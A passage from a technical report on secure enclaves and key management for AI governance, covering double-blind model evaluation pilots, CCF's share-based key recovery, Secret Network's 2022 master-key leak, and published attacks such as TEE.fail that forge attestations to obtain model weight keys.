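Besides forging scores, an attacker with an extracted attestation key could generate a key pair outside any enclave, put the public key in a forged attestation, and wait for both parties to encrypt their secrets with it. Discarding keys after a single use would not help, because the attacker would hold the private key from the start.

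Even with a neutral host, everyone who relies on an attestation must check that it came from one of that host's own chips. Otherwise a developer could buy a similar machine, extract its attestation key in private and use it to forge an audit record.

Imamura suggests cloud companies as hosts because they tightly control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret. This seems reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the result. But some cloud companies also develop AI models, and AWS both makes the Nitro enclave technology and runs the machines that use it.

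Schnabl and colleagues also mention repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves. A forger would then have to break all of them to fool anyone who requires every record to agree. But each additional platform receives the weights and the questions, so a thief could steal them by breaking any one platform.

### Pilots with AI developers

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first pilot, in which the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024 to test the procedure. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's confidential model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and shut down after delivering the results.

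Agreeing on and running the pilot evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect either organisation's real secrets.

A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context.

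The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes single-use keys much like those in Attestable Audits, in an enclave that the operator decommissions after the test. Both parties must approve the code before it runs. Either party may hide parts of its own code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Google could not meet that last condition. Gemini's software depends on proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work, so outsiders could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the process uses private signing keys.

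Google also ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. The weights stayed on Google's infrastructure, so the enclave mainly served to hide the prompts from Google, and the evidence that it did so depends heavily on trusting Google. The pilot is good evidence that a developer can run a commercial model this way, but weaker evidence that an auditor could catch a developer who wanted to cheat.

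The pilot also offered the public less than Attestable Audits would. The parties choose who receives the results, and no public log links a score to hashes of the model and the test. Trask and colleagues published no scores or running times. They instead cite NVIDIA's 2023 work for a computing overhead below 5%. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, which is consistent with the timings from 2024.

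The model ran on a single H100, so the pilot did not test the links between servers that a larger model would need. Some audits require access to a model's internals. Pour Demain tested interpretability tools inside enclaves and measured an overhead of 33–38%, according to Tinfoil (2026), the company whose enclave product it used. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

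## Confidential Consortium Framework: recovering keys by a vote of members

Losing an auditor's single-use key does little harm, but a key that protects the only copy of some data is harder to manage. If only the enclaves have the key, the data is lost when the last enclave fails. But anyone outside who has the key can decrypt the data on any computer, so the enclaves no longer control its use.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, deals with this by giving the owner one spare key. Normally a small security chip releases the disk key at startup if the machine has started with the expected software and settings. If the check fails, the owner has to type in the spare, a 48-digit recovery key that is often stored in their Microsoft account. Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* warns that the company's support staff cannot recreate a lost recovery key.

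Owners may need the spare key even when nothing is wrong with the machine. After a security update in July 2024, some computers showed the BitLocker recovery screen at startup, and anyone who could not find the 48-digit key was locked out of their disk. Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that this screen does not usually appear after an update, and fixed the problem in a later one. The fault affected Windows 10, Windows 11 and several editions of Windows Server, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft's latest SNAFU sees July security update throwing Windows users into BitLocker* (2024).

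Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) divides the recovery key among several organisations, which also vote on what software may use the data. A single recovery key is enough for a laptop, because its owner is allowed to read everything on it. But when a developer, an auditor and a regulator want joint control of a model key or a usage log, whoever holds a single recovery key can act without the other two.

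### How the machines share keys

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes CCF as open-source software for running a shared service on cloud machines that nobody has to trust. *Operators* run the machines, *members* vote on changes, and *users* send requests. The paper's main example is a group of banks. In AI governance, the service could be a KMS that stores the key to a model's weights, and the users would be the GPU servers that request the key.

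Each machine, or *node*, has its own enclave. One node, the primary, carries out each change and copies it to the others. The service records changes in a *ledger*, a file that it only ever adds to, and treats a change as final once a majority of nodes have it along with a signature. A service with n nodes can therefore survive the failure of

f = ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋

nodes, which is one out of three or two out of five. In tests on three machines with Intel SGX, it handled at least 65,000 requests per second, far more than a KMS for model weights would need.

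The operators store the ledger on ordinary disks. The service encrypts the application's private data before writing it there, but leaves proposals and votes unencrypted so that outsiders can audit them. The service uses three main keys.

| Key | Purpose | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity key | Proves to users that they have reached this service | In the enclave memory of every trusted node |
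| Ledger secret | Encrypts private data in the ledger | In the enclave memory of every trusted node, with an encrypted copy in the ledger |
| Node identity key | Identifies one node | In that node's enclave memory only |

A new node obtains the two shared keys by a form of attested key release in which the existing nodes act as the KMS:

1. An operator starts the node. Its enclave generates a node identity key and sends an attestation to the service.
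2. The service compares the measurement with a list that the members have approved, and records the node as pending.
3. The members vote on whether to trust the node.
4. If they agree, an existing node sends it the service identity key and the ledger secret over an encrypted connection. The new node then catches up with the ledger.

A node that crashes has to go through the same procedure and gets a new identity. Because the node never resumes from its own disk, the framework doesn't need monotonic counters to protect the node from rollback.

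In one test, the primary in a three-node service with three members was shut down. Users could still read data but could not change any until the two remaining nodes elected a new primary. Two members then voted to replace the dead node, so the service could again survive a failure.

### Voting on new software

A short program called the *constitution* sets the members' voting rules. By default, a proposal passes with a strict majority, so a service with four members needs three votes. A consortium can write different rules, such as a veto for some members or a higher threshold for some decisions. Members sign their votes, and the ledger stores the votes in plain text. A vote can be a small program that approves a proposal only under certain conditions. The service reruns all the votes on a proposal whenever a new vote arrives, according to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*.

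Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* explains how to replace the software on a service with three nodes while it keeps running.

1. The members vote to add the new version's measurement to the approved list.
2. The operators start three nodes with the new version, and the members vote to trust them. The service now has six nodes and can survive two failures.
3. The members vote to retire the old nodes. When the primary leaves, the others elect a new one, and for a few seconds the service cannot accept changes.
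4. Once the service reports that the old nodes are safe to remove, the operators shut them down.
5. The members vote to remove the old measurement from the list.

The members could easily forget the last step, since the service works without it. An attacker who starts the old, vulnerable version still needs the members to vote for its node, which an ordinary KMS would not require. But some constitutions let an operator add nodes without a vote, which removes this protection.

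Operators also have to avoid stopping most of the old nodes before the new ones have joined. Admitting a node requires a majority of the existing nodes, so a service that has lost its majority cannot admit replacements and has to go through disaster recovery.

The measurement doesn't always cover the whole application. Developers can write a CCF application in C++, which becomes part of the measured program, or in JavaScript, which the service stores in the ledger. Members can vote to replace a JavaScript application without starting new nodes or changing the measurement, so a client that checks only the attestation cannot tell which JavaScript application is running. An auditor can find out by reading the ledger, which contains the code itself, not just a hash.

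### Dividing a key into shares

CCF's recovery procedure relies on *secret sharing*, which divides a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

For k = 3 and n = 5, the method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. A computer picks a random parabola that passes through the secret s at x = 0,

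f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

where a and b are random numbers and p is a prime. Each member gets one point on the curve. Suppose s = 42, a = 10, b = 3 and p = 101. The five shares are then

f(1) = 55, f(2) = 74, f(3) = 99, f(4) = 29, f(5) = 66

The first three members can recover the secret by calculating

3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 99 = 42

If only the first two cooperate, they know that s = f(3) − 57 (mod 101), but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 100, so s could be too. Real keys are much larger, but the calculation works the same way.

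With k = 3 and n = 5, the key can still be recovered if two members lose their shares. Any three members can collude to rebuild the key or block its recovery by refusing to take part.

The general rule follows from counting the shares that remain. If m members lose their shares or refuse to submit them, n − m shares are left, and recovery works only if n − m ≥ k. The group can therefore do without n − k members, while n − k + 1 can block recovery. Stealing the key takes k members. Adding the number needed to steal the key to the number needed to block recovery gives

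k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

For a given number of members, each extra share that a thief needs therefore makes recovery easier to block by one member.

| Shares needed, out of 5 | Shares the group can lose | Members who can steal the key | Members who can block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Making it harder both to steal the key and to block recovery requires adding members. If each should take at least t members, the group needs 2t − 1, which is five for t = 3 and seven for t = 4. The same would apply to states that shared a key under a treaty.

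Lost shares and refusals also add up. If recovery needs three of five members' shares (k = 3) and two members have lost theirs, a refusal by any one of the others blocks recovery.

If an operator starts a CCF service without choosing a recovery threshold, the threshold defaults to the initial number of members, according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*. This default protects best against collusion, but a single lost share makes recovery impossible. A consortium should probably choose a lower threshold before it stores anything irreplaceable.

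### Recovering from the loss of most nodes

CCF does not divide the ledger secret L directly. The service encrypts L with a wrapping key W, divides W into shares, and encrypts each share with one member's public key. It stores all of this in the ledger:

Enc(W, L), Enc(P₁, share 1), …, Enc(Pₙ, share n)

where P₁ to Pₙ are the members' public keys. A single surviving copy of the ledger and any k members are therefore enough to recover the data, even if every enclave has failed. RAND's policy of irrecoverable keys for SL5 would not allow this, because the shares are an alternative way to reach the key.

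Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* covers the operators' part of the procedure, and Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* covers the members' part.

1. The operators copy every surviving ledger file and start a node in recovery mode. If they don't know which ledger is the most recent, they start one node for each and compare them. In Microsoft's example, one ledger has signed entries up to number 203 and another up to 243, so the operators keep the second.
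2. The node reads the unencrypted part of the ledger and generates a new service identity. Other nodes can now join.
3. The members vote on whether to open the recovered service. The proposal contains both the old and the new identity, so a vote for one recovery does not count for another.
4. Members download their encrypted shares, decrypt them with their private keys, and send them to the service. They need not be the same members who voted for the recovery.
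5. When the service has k shares, the enclave rebuilds W, decrypts L, and uses it to decrypt the private data. Users can continue once a majority of nodes have finished.

The members must check the new node's attestation before step 4. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could run an imitation of the service outside an enclave, collect shares from k members, rebuild W and read everything.

Users can tell from the new identity that a recovery has taken place. Their software will not recognise the service's new certificate, so the operators have to distribute it. Users should accept it only after checking that the service has a valid attestation and that the ledger shows the members approved this particular identity, rather than relying on the operator alone.

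Recovery can lose transactions that the old service had reported as final, so users should also check that their latest ones are still there. This loss brings back the rollback problem that CCF otherwise avoids. An operator who wants to reset a query quota could keep an early copy of the ledger, shut down every node, report a disaster, and supply that copy. The members might approve the recovery without noticing that the ledger is out of date.

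CCF can issue *receipts*, signed proofs that the ledger contained a particular transaction. A regulator that regularly collects receipts for the query count can use them to show when the operator's ledger is out of date. The regulator must keep them where the operator cannot reach them.

Microsoft is also testing recovery without the members' shares. On AMD's SEV-SNP, a node can seal the ledger secret to its own processor, software and policy, and decrypt it after a restart. This would help after a power cut, but if the processor has failed or the software has changed, the service still needs the members' shares. A second experimental feature lets the nodes choose the best ledger and reopen the service. If they cannot all reach one another before a time limit, they may start two versions of the service.

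Together, these features could restart a service without any action by the members. That is convenient for a company, but a consortium that wants the power to refuse a recovery would have to leave them off. The ledger records which kind of recovery took place, so members can at least find out afterwards.

### Replacing ledger keys and shares

Members can vote to replace the ledger secret, for example after removing a node that may have leaked it. The primary generates a new secret and encrypts it separately for each of the other nodes. The service encrypts every later entry with the new secret but does not re-encrypt the old ones.

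Suppose the members have replaced the secret twice, so that the service has used L₁, L₂ and now L₃. To keep the history readable, Microsoft has the service encrypt each old secret with the next one and store the results in the ledger:

Enc(L₂, L₁), Enc(L₃, L₂)

Members need only their most recent shares to recover the whole history. Replacing the secret limits the harm only from leaks that happened before the replacement. Someone who stole L₁ can read entries up to the first replacement and nothing later, but someone who steals L₃ and has a copy of the ledger can decrypt L₂, then L₁, and so read everything.

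As with any wrapping key, replacing the ledger secret does not help if a model key stored in the ledger has itself leaked.

The service issues new shares when a member with a share joins or leaves, when the members replace the ledger secret, and when they vote for new shares. The old shares remain usable because old copies of the ledger still contain the ledger secret encrypted with the old wrapping key, and k old shares can rebuild that key. If k = 3 and the consortium expels a member but changes only the shares, the expelled member and two others could combine their old shares, recover the ledger secret, and read new entries too. The remaining members should therefore replace the ledger secret as well.

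### Whether operators really stay out

Howard and colleagues assume that operators may be dishonest. Their design also doesn't require trust in any individual member, as long as the members are independent of one another and have a suitable constitution. How well the design keeps operators out depends on who can approve new code.

Microsoft's *Governance* describes two likely arrangements. In one, the operators are not members. They can start nodes and prepare a recovery, but cannot change the software or admit a node without a vote. This keeps them from accessing the data, but replacing a broken machine or installing an urgent security patch has to wait until enough members have voted.

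In the other arrangement, the operator is also a member and can add nodes and approve code without a vote. The constitution can still forbid the operator from adding members or completing a recovery. Microsoft acknowledges that this protection is weak, because the operator could approve a new version that ignores the constitution. That version could also print the ledger secret, so the operator could obtain the keys by approving its measurement and starting one node.

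Requiring a vote only changes how many people must agree. With five members and the default majority rule, any three can approve a program that reads all the data. Together, they have the same power as a single holder of a signing key under SGX's signer policy. If the application is written in JavaScript, they can do this without starting a new node.

The ledger would show who voted for the malicious program. For a C++ application, it would contain only a hash, so the other members would need the source code and a reproducible build to find out what the program did. They might learn this only after the program had copied the data.

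If the recovery threshold k is 3, three colluding members can recover the ledger secret without an enclave or a vote, and without leaving a record. They can take their encrypted shares from a copy of the ledger, decrypt them with their own private keys, and rebuild the wrapping key on a laptop. The ledger secret is thus bound to enclaves only as long as fewer than k members collude.

Raising k to five would not be enough to stop them, because members can change the recovery threshold by an ordinary vote. While the service is running, three of the five could lower it to one and vote for new shares. The real protection is therefore the smallest number of members who can do any of the following:

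- approve new code and the nodes to run it
- change the constitution
- lower the recovery threshold
- rebuild the wrapping key from their shares

A consortium could require four votes out of five for each of the first three and set k = 4. Three colluding members could then do none of these things, but any two members could block a recovery or a security patch. Giving the auditor a veto would also stop malicious code, but it would not stop members from combining their shares in private.

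Howard and colleagues advise members to examine each proposal for leaks before voting. The protection depends on enough members having the staff and time to do so, because a regulator that approves every measurement the developer sends does not constrain the developer.

### Keys for confidential AI inference

Microsoft appears to use CCF to manage keys for a confidential AI service, but not in the way an AI governance consortium would want.

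*Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a service that hides users' prompts from Microsoft. A key management service (KMS) in an enclave generates key pairs and replaces them periodically. Users encrypt prompts with the public key, and the KMS releases the private key only to attested GPU machines running approved software. These keys protect prompts and responses, not model weights.

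The KMS probably runs on CCF, although its description does not name the framework. Microsoft's *Attested OHTTP Client*, a sample program for sending prompts to the service, contacts the KMS at an internet address that belongs to Azure Confidential Ledger. Microsoft's *CCF* says the company built Azure Confidential Ledger on CCF.

Outside members do not seem to vote on its rules. Microsoft's administrators can change the release policy, and users cannot veto the changes, but a public ledger records every change for auditors to inspect. Russinovich argues that a service with many users cannot wait for all of them to approve an urgent fix. A small group of regulators and auditors might be able to vote in time.

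Microsoft has since built a separate service, Signing Transparency, to record updates to its confidential services. It runs in an enclave on top of CCF and lets customers look up which software Microsoft has deployed. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes an outside review of the service and of CCF. The review ran from late April to mid-June 2025 and included reading the code and feeding the software malformed inputs. A public record like this makes it risky for Microsoft to deploy malicious code but does not prevent it.

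The AI service is still small. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists confidential inference with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, as a preview and Azure Confidential Ledger as generally available. Microsoft suggests that customers who run models on their own confidential GPU machines in Azure release keys from its Managed HSM, a key service based on hardware security modules. A developer who wanted several organisations to vote on access to its model weights would have to build its own key management service on CCF.

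## Secret Network: one master key shared by every enclave

CCF gives its ledger secret to a new machine only after the members have voted to trust that machine. Secret Network, a public blockchain launched in 2020, had no such vote. Anyone with a suitable Intel processor could start a machine, and it would receive the master key to all users' data once it passed attestation. Researchers extracted the key in 2022, and this is now the best-documented case of a master key leaking from enclaves.

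A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many independent machines, and *smart contracts* are programs that those machines run on it. Most blockchains leave the contracts' data readable by anyone. Secret Network encrypts the data and decrypts it only inside SGX enclaves, so that people can pay each other or trade digital assets without revealing their balances.

### How every machine gets the seed

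The keys all derive from one random 256-bit number, the *consensus seed*, which dates from the network's start. Every enclave holds the seed and derives the same private key x from it. The matching public key is P = xG, where G is a public constant and the multiplication is of a kind that nobody knows how to reverse. To send a private message, a user's software picks a one-time secret u and encrypts the message with

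k = F(uP)

The sender posts the ciphertext together with U = uG. The enclaves can compute the same k because xU = xuG = uP. But U stays on the public ledger, so anyone who learns x can compute k for every message users have sent under that seed.

A new machine joined as follows.

1. Its enclave produced an attestation, which Intel's attestation service checked and signed.
2. The operator posted the signed result on the blockchain as a registration.
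3. The network passed the seed to the new enclave.
4. The enclave sealed the seed to its disk.

The sealing followed SGX's signer policy, so any program signed by SCRT Labs, the company that develops the network, could unseal the seed. Version 1.18 switched to the exact-program policy. The announcement, *Secret Network v 1.18*, explains that the old program now exports the seed only to a successor the community has approved. If a faulty upgrade halts the network, validators (the operators who confirm new entries) can approve a replacement program with 66% of the voting power, or with the signatures of 11 of 25 named validators. In principle, 11 of those named validators could collude to approve a program that prints the seed.

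### The 2022 exposure

ÆPIC Leak was a flaw in some Intel processors that let software read data the chip had failed to clear, including enclaves' secrets. SGX.Fail, a study of how well Intel's updates protect real products, tested whether the flaw affected Secret Network. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' own account, describes buying a vulnerable machine and registering it by following the network's public instructions. The machine passed attestation and received the seed, which the researchers then extracted.

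The researchers set out to see whether the network was vulnerable and "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network", as one of them, Andrew Miller, put it in The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). They obtained the seeds of both the main network and the test network. To prove it, they signed a message with a key derived from the main network's seed. They then destroyed their copies of that network's keys.

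Anyone with the seed could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began. They could not have used it to spend other people's money, but if a contract stored passwords or access keys, they could have used those to get at whatever they protected.

The attack needed little access or money. Cheap PCs with the flaw were widely available, and anyone could join the network without expertise. Extracting the seed took expertise, but an attacker could do it offline at any later time.

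| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers of ÆPIC Leak report it privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1–3 October | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and notify SCRT Labs |
| 4 October | SCRT Labs stops all new registrations |
| 2 November | An upgrade ejects vulnerable machines, and processor types without the flaw may join again |
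| 29 November | Attestation can now tell patched machines from unpatched ones |

Vulnerable machines could join the network for eight weeks after the flaw became public. Intel had originally planned to update its attestation checks on 7 March 2023, 30 weeks after disclosure. It moved the update forward to November, but some popular servers and desktops were not covered until January.

Intel delays because a patch has to reach machines through their manufacturers, who took almost two months on average for the six SGX flaws the researchers surveyed. Rejecting unpatched machines at once would cut off honest owners who had no patch to install. PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted films, accepted outdated machines indefinitely for a similar reason, and the researchers extracted its disc keys too. An AI developer whose customers run their own servers would also have to choose between cutting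 off honest customers and accepting unpatched machines.

But a service does not have to wait for Intel. SCRT Labs could have stopped registrations on 9 August, and the researchers recommend stopping them automatically whenever a new flaw becomes public. The company acted faster after the next serious flaw, Downfall. It froze registration in August 2023, the same month researchers disclosed the flaw, according to Secret Network's *Proposals of #264* (2023).

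### Did anyone else take the seed?

Secret Network (2022) said that SCRT Labs was confident no data had leaked. Fewer than 5% of the machines that had joined were vulnerable. About 20 of the vulnerable machines, including the researchers' own, had joined since the flaw became public. SCRT Labs could link nearly all the others to known operators with no malicious intent.

The researchers wrote that nobody can know for certain, and their caution seems better founded. The operator of an existing machine could have passed the seed to a vulnerable one without registering it on the blockchain, so a count of registrations would miss a careful attacker. The upgrade ejected vulnerable machines and deleted their secrets, but an operator who had copied the sealed file beforehand could still extract the seed from it on the same unpatched processor.

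### Replacing the seed

At the time of the exposure, the network had no way to change its seed. SCRT Labs built one and first used it in version 1.7, as Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* describes. An SCRT Labs service supplied the new seed to each machine that installed the upgrade. The machine had to attest twice, the second time with a random four-byte challenge from the service, so that nobody could reuse an old attestation.

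After the upgrade, the enclaves encrypted new data with keys from the new seed but left existing data unchanged. They therefore needed both seeds and a way to tell which one applied to each stored value. SCRT Labs planned to re-encrypt the contracts' current data later.

Re-encrypting those data would protect future changes but not the history. The ledger is public, so anyone may have kept a copy from before the upgrade, and the old seed still decrypts it. Someone who steals a company's key may never get the encrypted file, but a blockchain makes its encrypted data public from the start.

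New machines also received both seeds when they joined, so replacing the seed limited the harm from an earlier leak but not from a later one. CCF's chain of old ledger secrets has the same limitation.

The change itself was risky. A critical bug in version 1.7.0 stopped new machines from joining and existing ones from restarting, according to Secret Network's change log.

Version 1.21.6, which token holders approved in September 2025, made it possible to replace the seed as part of any upgrade. Secret Network's *Seed Server (only for Seed Rotation)* describes a procedure in which one party runs an enclave that generates the new seed. That party publishes the matching public keys beforehand, and the upgrade script includes them so that other machines can check what they receive. The server stays online for several days for latecomers, after which anyone who missed the upgrade has to register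 again.

### WireTap: a seed for a false enclave

In 2022, the researchers needed a genuine enclave to extract the seed. In September 2025, a team that included several of them showed that they could obtain it with an imitation enclave. Their attack, WireTap, requires special measuring equipment and physical access to a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processor. SecurityWeek reported that the team extracted the machine's attestation key in under 45 minutes.

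With that key they could sign an attestation for any program. They made a false enclave that posed as a legitimate member of Secret Network's test network, obtained the keys to the contracts' data, and could decrypt those data across the whole network. (*The Forking Way* had already shown a cloning attack on the test network in 2024, in which one copy of a contract answers queries meant for another.)

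Secret Network replied that WireTap was a weakness of Intel's hardware, not of the network, and that the researchers had assured it they took nothing from the main network. By then, version 1.22 had blocked new machines from joining, restricted the network to a list of known machines, and replaced the seed in case someone else had found the same technique earlier. The list does the most to prevent a repeat of WireTap, because replacing the seed helps little if an attacker can obtain the new one with another forged attestation.

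Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, so the network could not expect a patch that would let it reopen as before. In the next version, token holders voted on whether to admit new machines, but machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud could join without a vote. Secret Network (2026) calls this "semi-permissioned". The change brought the network close to CCF's arrangement, though the Azure exception relies on Microsoft to keep attackers away from its servers. The network later also accepted machines with other proof that they were in a secure data centre.

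SCRT Labs has since withdrawn. In July 2026, *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026) announced that the company would end its support on 1 September and that the network would need outside validators to survive. A community group scheduled a vote in August on continuing without the company. Its proposal, *Secret^3*, warns that the chain "has not been well maintained for some time". It is unclear whether the proposal passed. Either way, the encrypted history is still public and former operators may still have sealed copies of the seeds, but it is no longer clear who would stop registrations if another flaw were found.

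### The weakest of n machines

If n machines hold the same key and an attacker can break into each with independent probability p, the chance that the key leaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1%, that is about 3% with three machines and 63% with a hundred. A few copies are enough to guard against losing the key. If each machine also has a 1% chance of failing, all three fail together only once in a million cases. Beyond that, each new copy mostly adds risk. *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a design for private smart contracts, described this tension between availability and exposure before Secret Network launched.

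The formula underestimates the risk in an open network, where an attacker can buy and register the weakest hardware model that still passes attestation instead of breaking into someone else's machine. p is therefore close to 1 for at least one machine.

### What separate keys would have limited

Secret Network uses many different keys, but they give no protection against a stolen seed, because every machine can derive all of them from that seed. Separate keys help only if the machine that uses one cannot compute the others.

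Ekiden achieves this by splitting each contract's long-term key s among a committee of enclaves, using the same kind of shares as CCF. A machine that needs to run the contract during period t proves by attestation that it is running the right program. Each committee member i then raises H(t), a hash of t, to the power of its share sᵢ and sends the result to the machine. The machine combines the results into the key for that period, H(t)ˢ.

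With h = H(t) and the first three shares from the CCF example (55, 74 and 99), the machine computes

(h⁵⁵)³ × (h⁷⁴)⁻³ × h⁹⁹ = h⁴²

The machine now has the period key but not the secret, s = 42, so it cannot compute the key for any other period. Nobody ever rebuilds s. The committee also limits how many keys each machine may request per period, so a compromised machine cannot collect them all.

Suppose a network runs 1,000 contracts for 60 months and each machine may serve 20 of those contracts. An attacker with a copy of the ledger breaks into one machine in the last month and is caught before that month ends. The exposure, counted in months of one contract's data, would be as follows.

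| Keys | Exposed, out of 60,000 |
|---|---|
| One seed for everything | 60,000 |
| A new seed each month, with every machine keeping the old ones | 60,000 |
| A new seed each month, with machines deleting the old ones | 1,000 |
| One key per contract | 1,200 |
| One key per contract and month | 20 |

Secret Network's replacements correspond to the second row but happened much less often. Moving to the third or fifth row would require re-encrypting all live data every month. The committee would also have to refuse requests for old keys, so users who wanted their history would have to keep it themselves.

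Ekiden assumes that an attacker can break only a small fraction of the enclaves, but a flaw like ÆPIC Leak affects every machine with the same processor at once. An attacker who buys ten machines can also get ten times as many keys as one machine is allowed.

Later designs adopt parts of this approach. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026), a proposal for European digital identity wallets, splits a seed among several enclaves and derives a separate key for each period. Unlike Ekiden, it briefly rebuilds the seed inside one enclave, so an attacker who controls that machine at the right moment could obtain the seed. In its roadmap for 2026, Secret Network planned to store only part of the seed on each machine, but acknowledged that this would not fully protect against physical attacks like WireTap.

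*ODYSSEY* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each client choose which machines run its transactions. The others receive only the results, so fewer machines could observe the client's data through side channels. But all the enclaves still share one decryption key, and Yang and colleagues assume that no side channel can reveal it. A flaw that exposed the key, as ÆPIC Leak did, would let an attacker decrypt every client's transactions.

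For AI governance, the benefit of separate keys depends on what they protect. Users' prompts and usage logs differ from one customer to the next, so separate keys would confine a breach to one customer's data or one month's data. Model weights are the same for every customer, so a thief who broke into any one customer's enclave would get the whole model, even if the developer had encrypted it with a different key for each of 100 customers. Separate keys would let the developer cut off one customer without disturbing the rest, but the developer could make theft less likely only by sending the model to fewer or better-protected machines.

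## Extracted attestation keys: what TEE.fail and the AMD Milan attack did to key release

Someone who extracts the attestation key from a single processor can make an ordinary computer pass for an approved enclave. A KMS that works as designed will then send that computer the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The forged attestation meets every condition in the release policy. It contains the measurement of the approved software, the KMS's latest random number, and a public key whose private half the forger holds. The signature is valid and its certificate chain ends at the chip maker, so the KMS encrypts the weight key with the forger's public key and sends it. No enclave is running, and the forger reads the weight key from ordinary memory.

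Most precautions developers take with key release do not help here. Encrypting the reply for a particular enclave fails because the forger supplied the public key. Source-code audits and reproducible builds fail because the forger copies the approved program's measurement without running the program.

Other leaks from an enclave expose less.

| What an attacker extracts | What it exposes |
|---|---|
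| The contents of one enclave | The keys and data in that enclave |
| The sealing secret of one chip | The files that enclaves have sealed on that chip |
| The attestation key of one chip | Any key that a service would release to an approved enclave on that type of chip |

To get an enclave's contents or sealed files, an attacker has to break into the machine that holds them. But an attestation key is just as useful if it comes from a server the attacker bought second-hand, which never held the developer's data.

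The forger still needs the encrypted weights, and a KMS may also require a login credential. An outside thief would have to steal both, but a customer who runs the model on its own premises already has them.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that extracting an attestation key from a modern Intel server is cheap. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

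The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory. The interposer records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

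The attack works because these servers encrypt memory deterministically. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt a value but can recognise when it recurs, and the pattern of repeats while a program signs something can reveal the signing key.

Intel's original SGX, on ordinary PCs, did not have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. AI developers cannot simply go back to the older design because large models need that capacity.

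The results differed between manufacturers.

- **Intel:** The researchers extracted the key with which a chip certifies its own attestation keys. SGX and TDX both depend on it, so they could sign false attestations for either one on any computer. The machine had Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", which means that it had every available patch.
- **AMD:** They recovered signing keys from a program in a virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest server design at the time. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone who taps the memory bus. The researchers did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.
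- **NVIDIA:** They did not extract a key from a GPU. Once they could forge the Intel attestation, they could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and run AI workloads with no protection at all.

The NVIDIA result undermines confidential inference policies that require evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The GPU check depends on the processor check, because the KMS relies on the processor's enclave to confirm that the GPU is attached to the same machine. An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation can therefore defeat both.

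Chuang and colleagues also used the interposer to extract one Secret Network machine's private key from its enclave, and that key gave them the network's master key. An attacker may therefore not need to forge anything. A customer could try to extract an enclave's private key in a similar way and use it to decrypt the KMS's reply, which contains the key to the model's weights. The customer already has the encrypted file and needs only its key. Recovering terabytes of weights from patterns in the ciphertext would be much harder than extracting a private key.

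Intel and AMD both consider the attack out of scope because it requires physical access, and SC Media reported that neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel has said that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. The weakness will therefore last as long as the servers do, and a KMS cannot avoid it by requiring the latest firmware.

Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, target the older DDR4 memory. WireTap broke into Secret Network's test network. Battering RAM also uses a cheap interposer, but it makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address.

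### How AMD ties attestation keys to firmware versions

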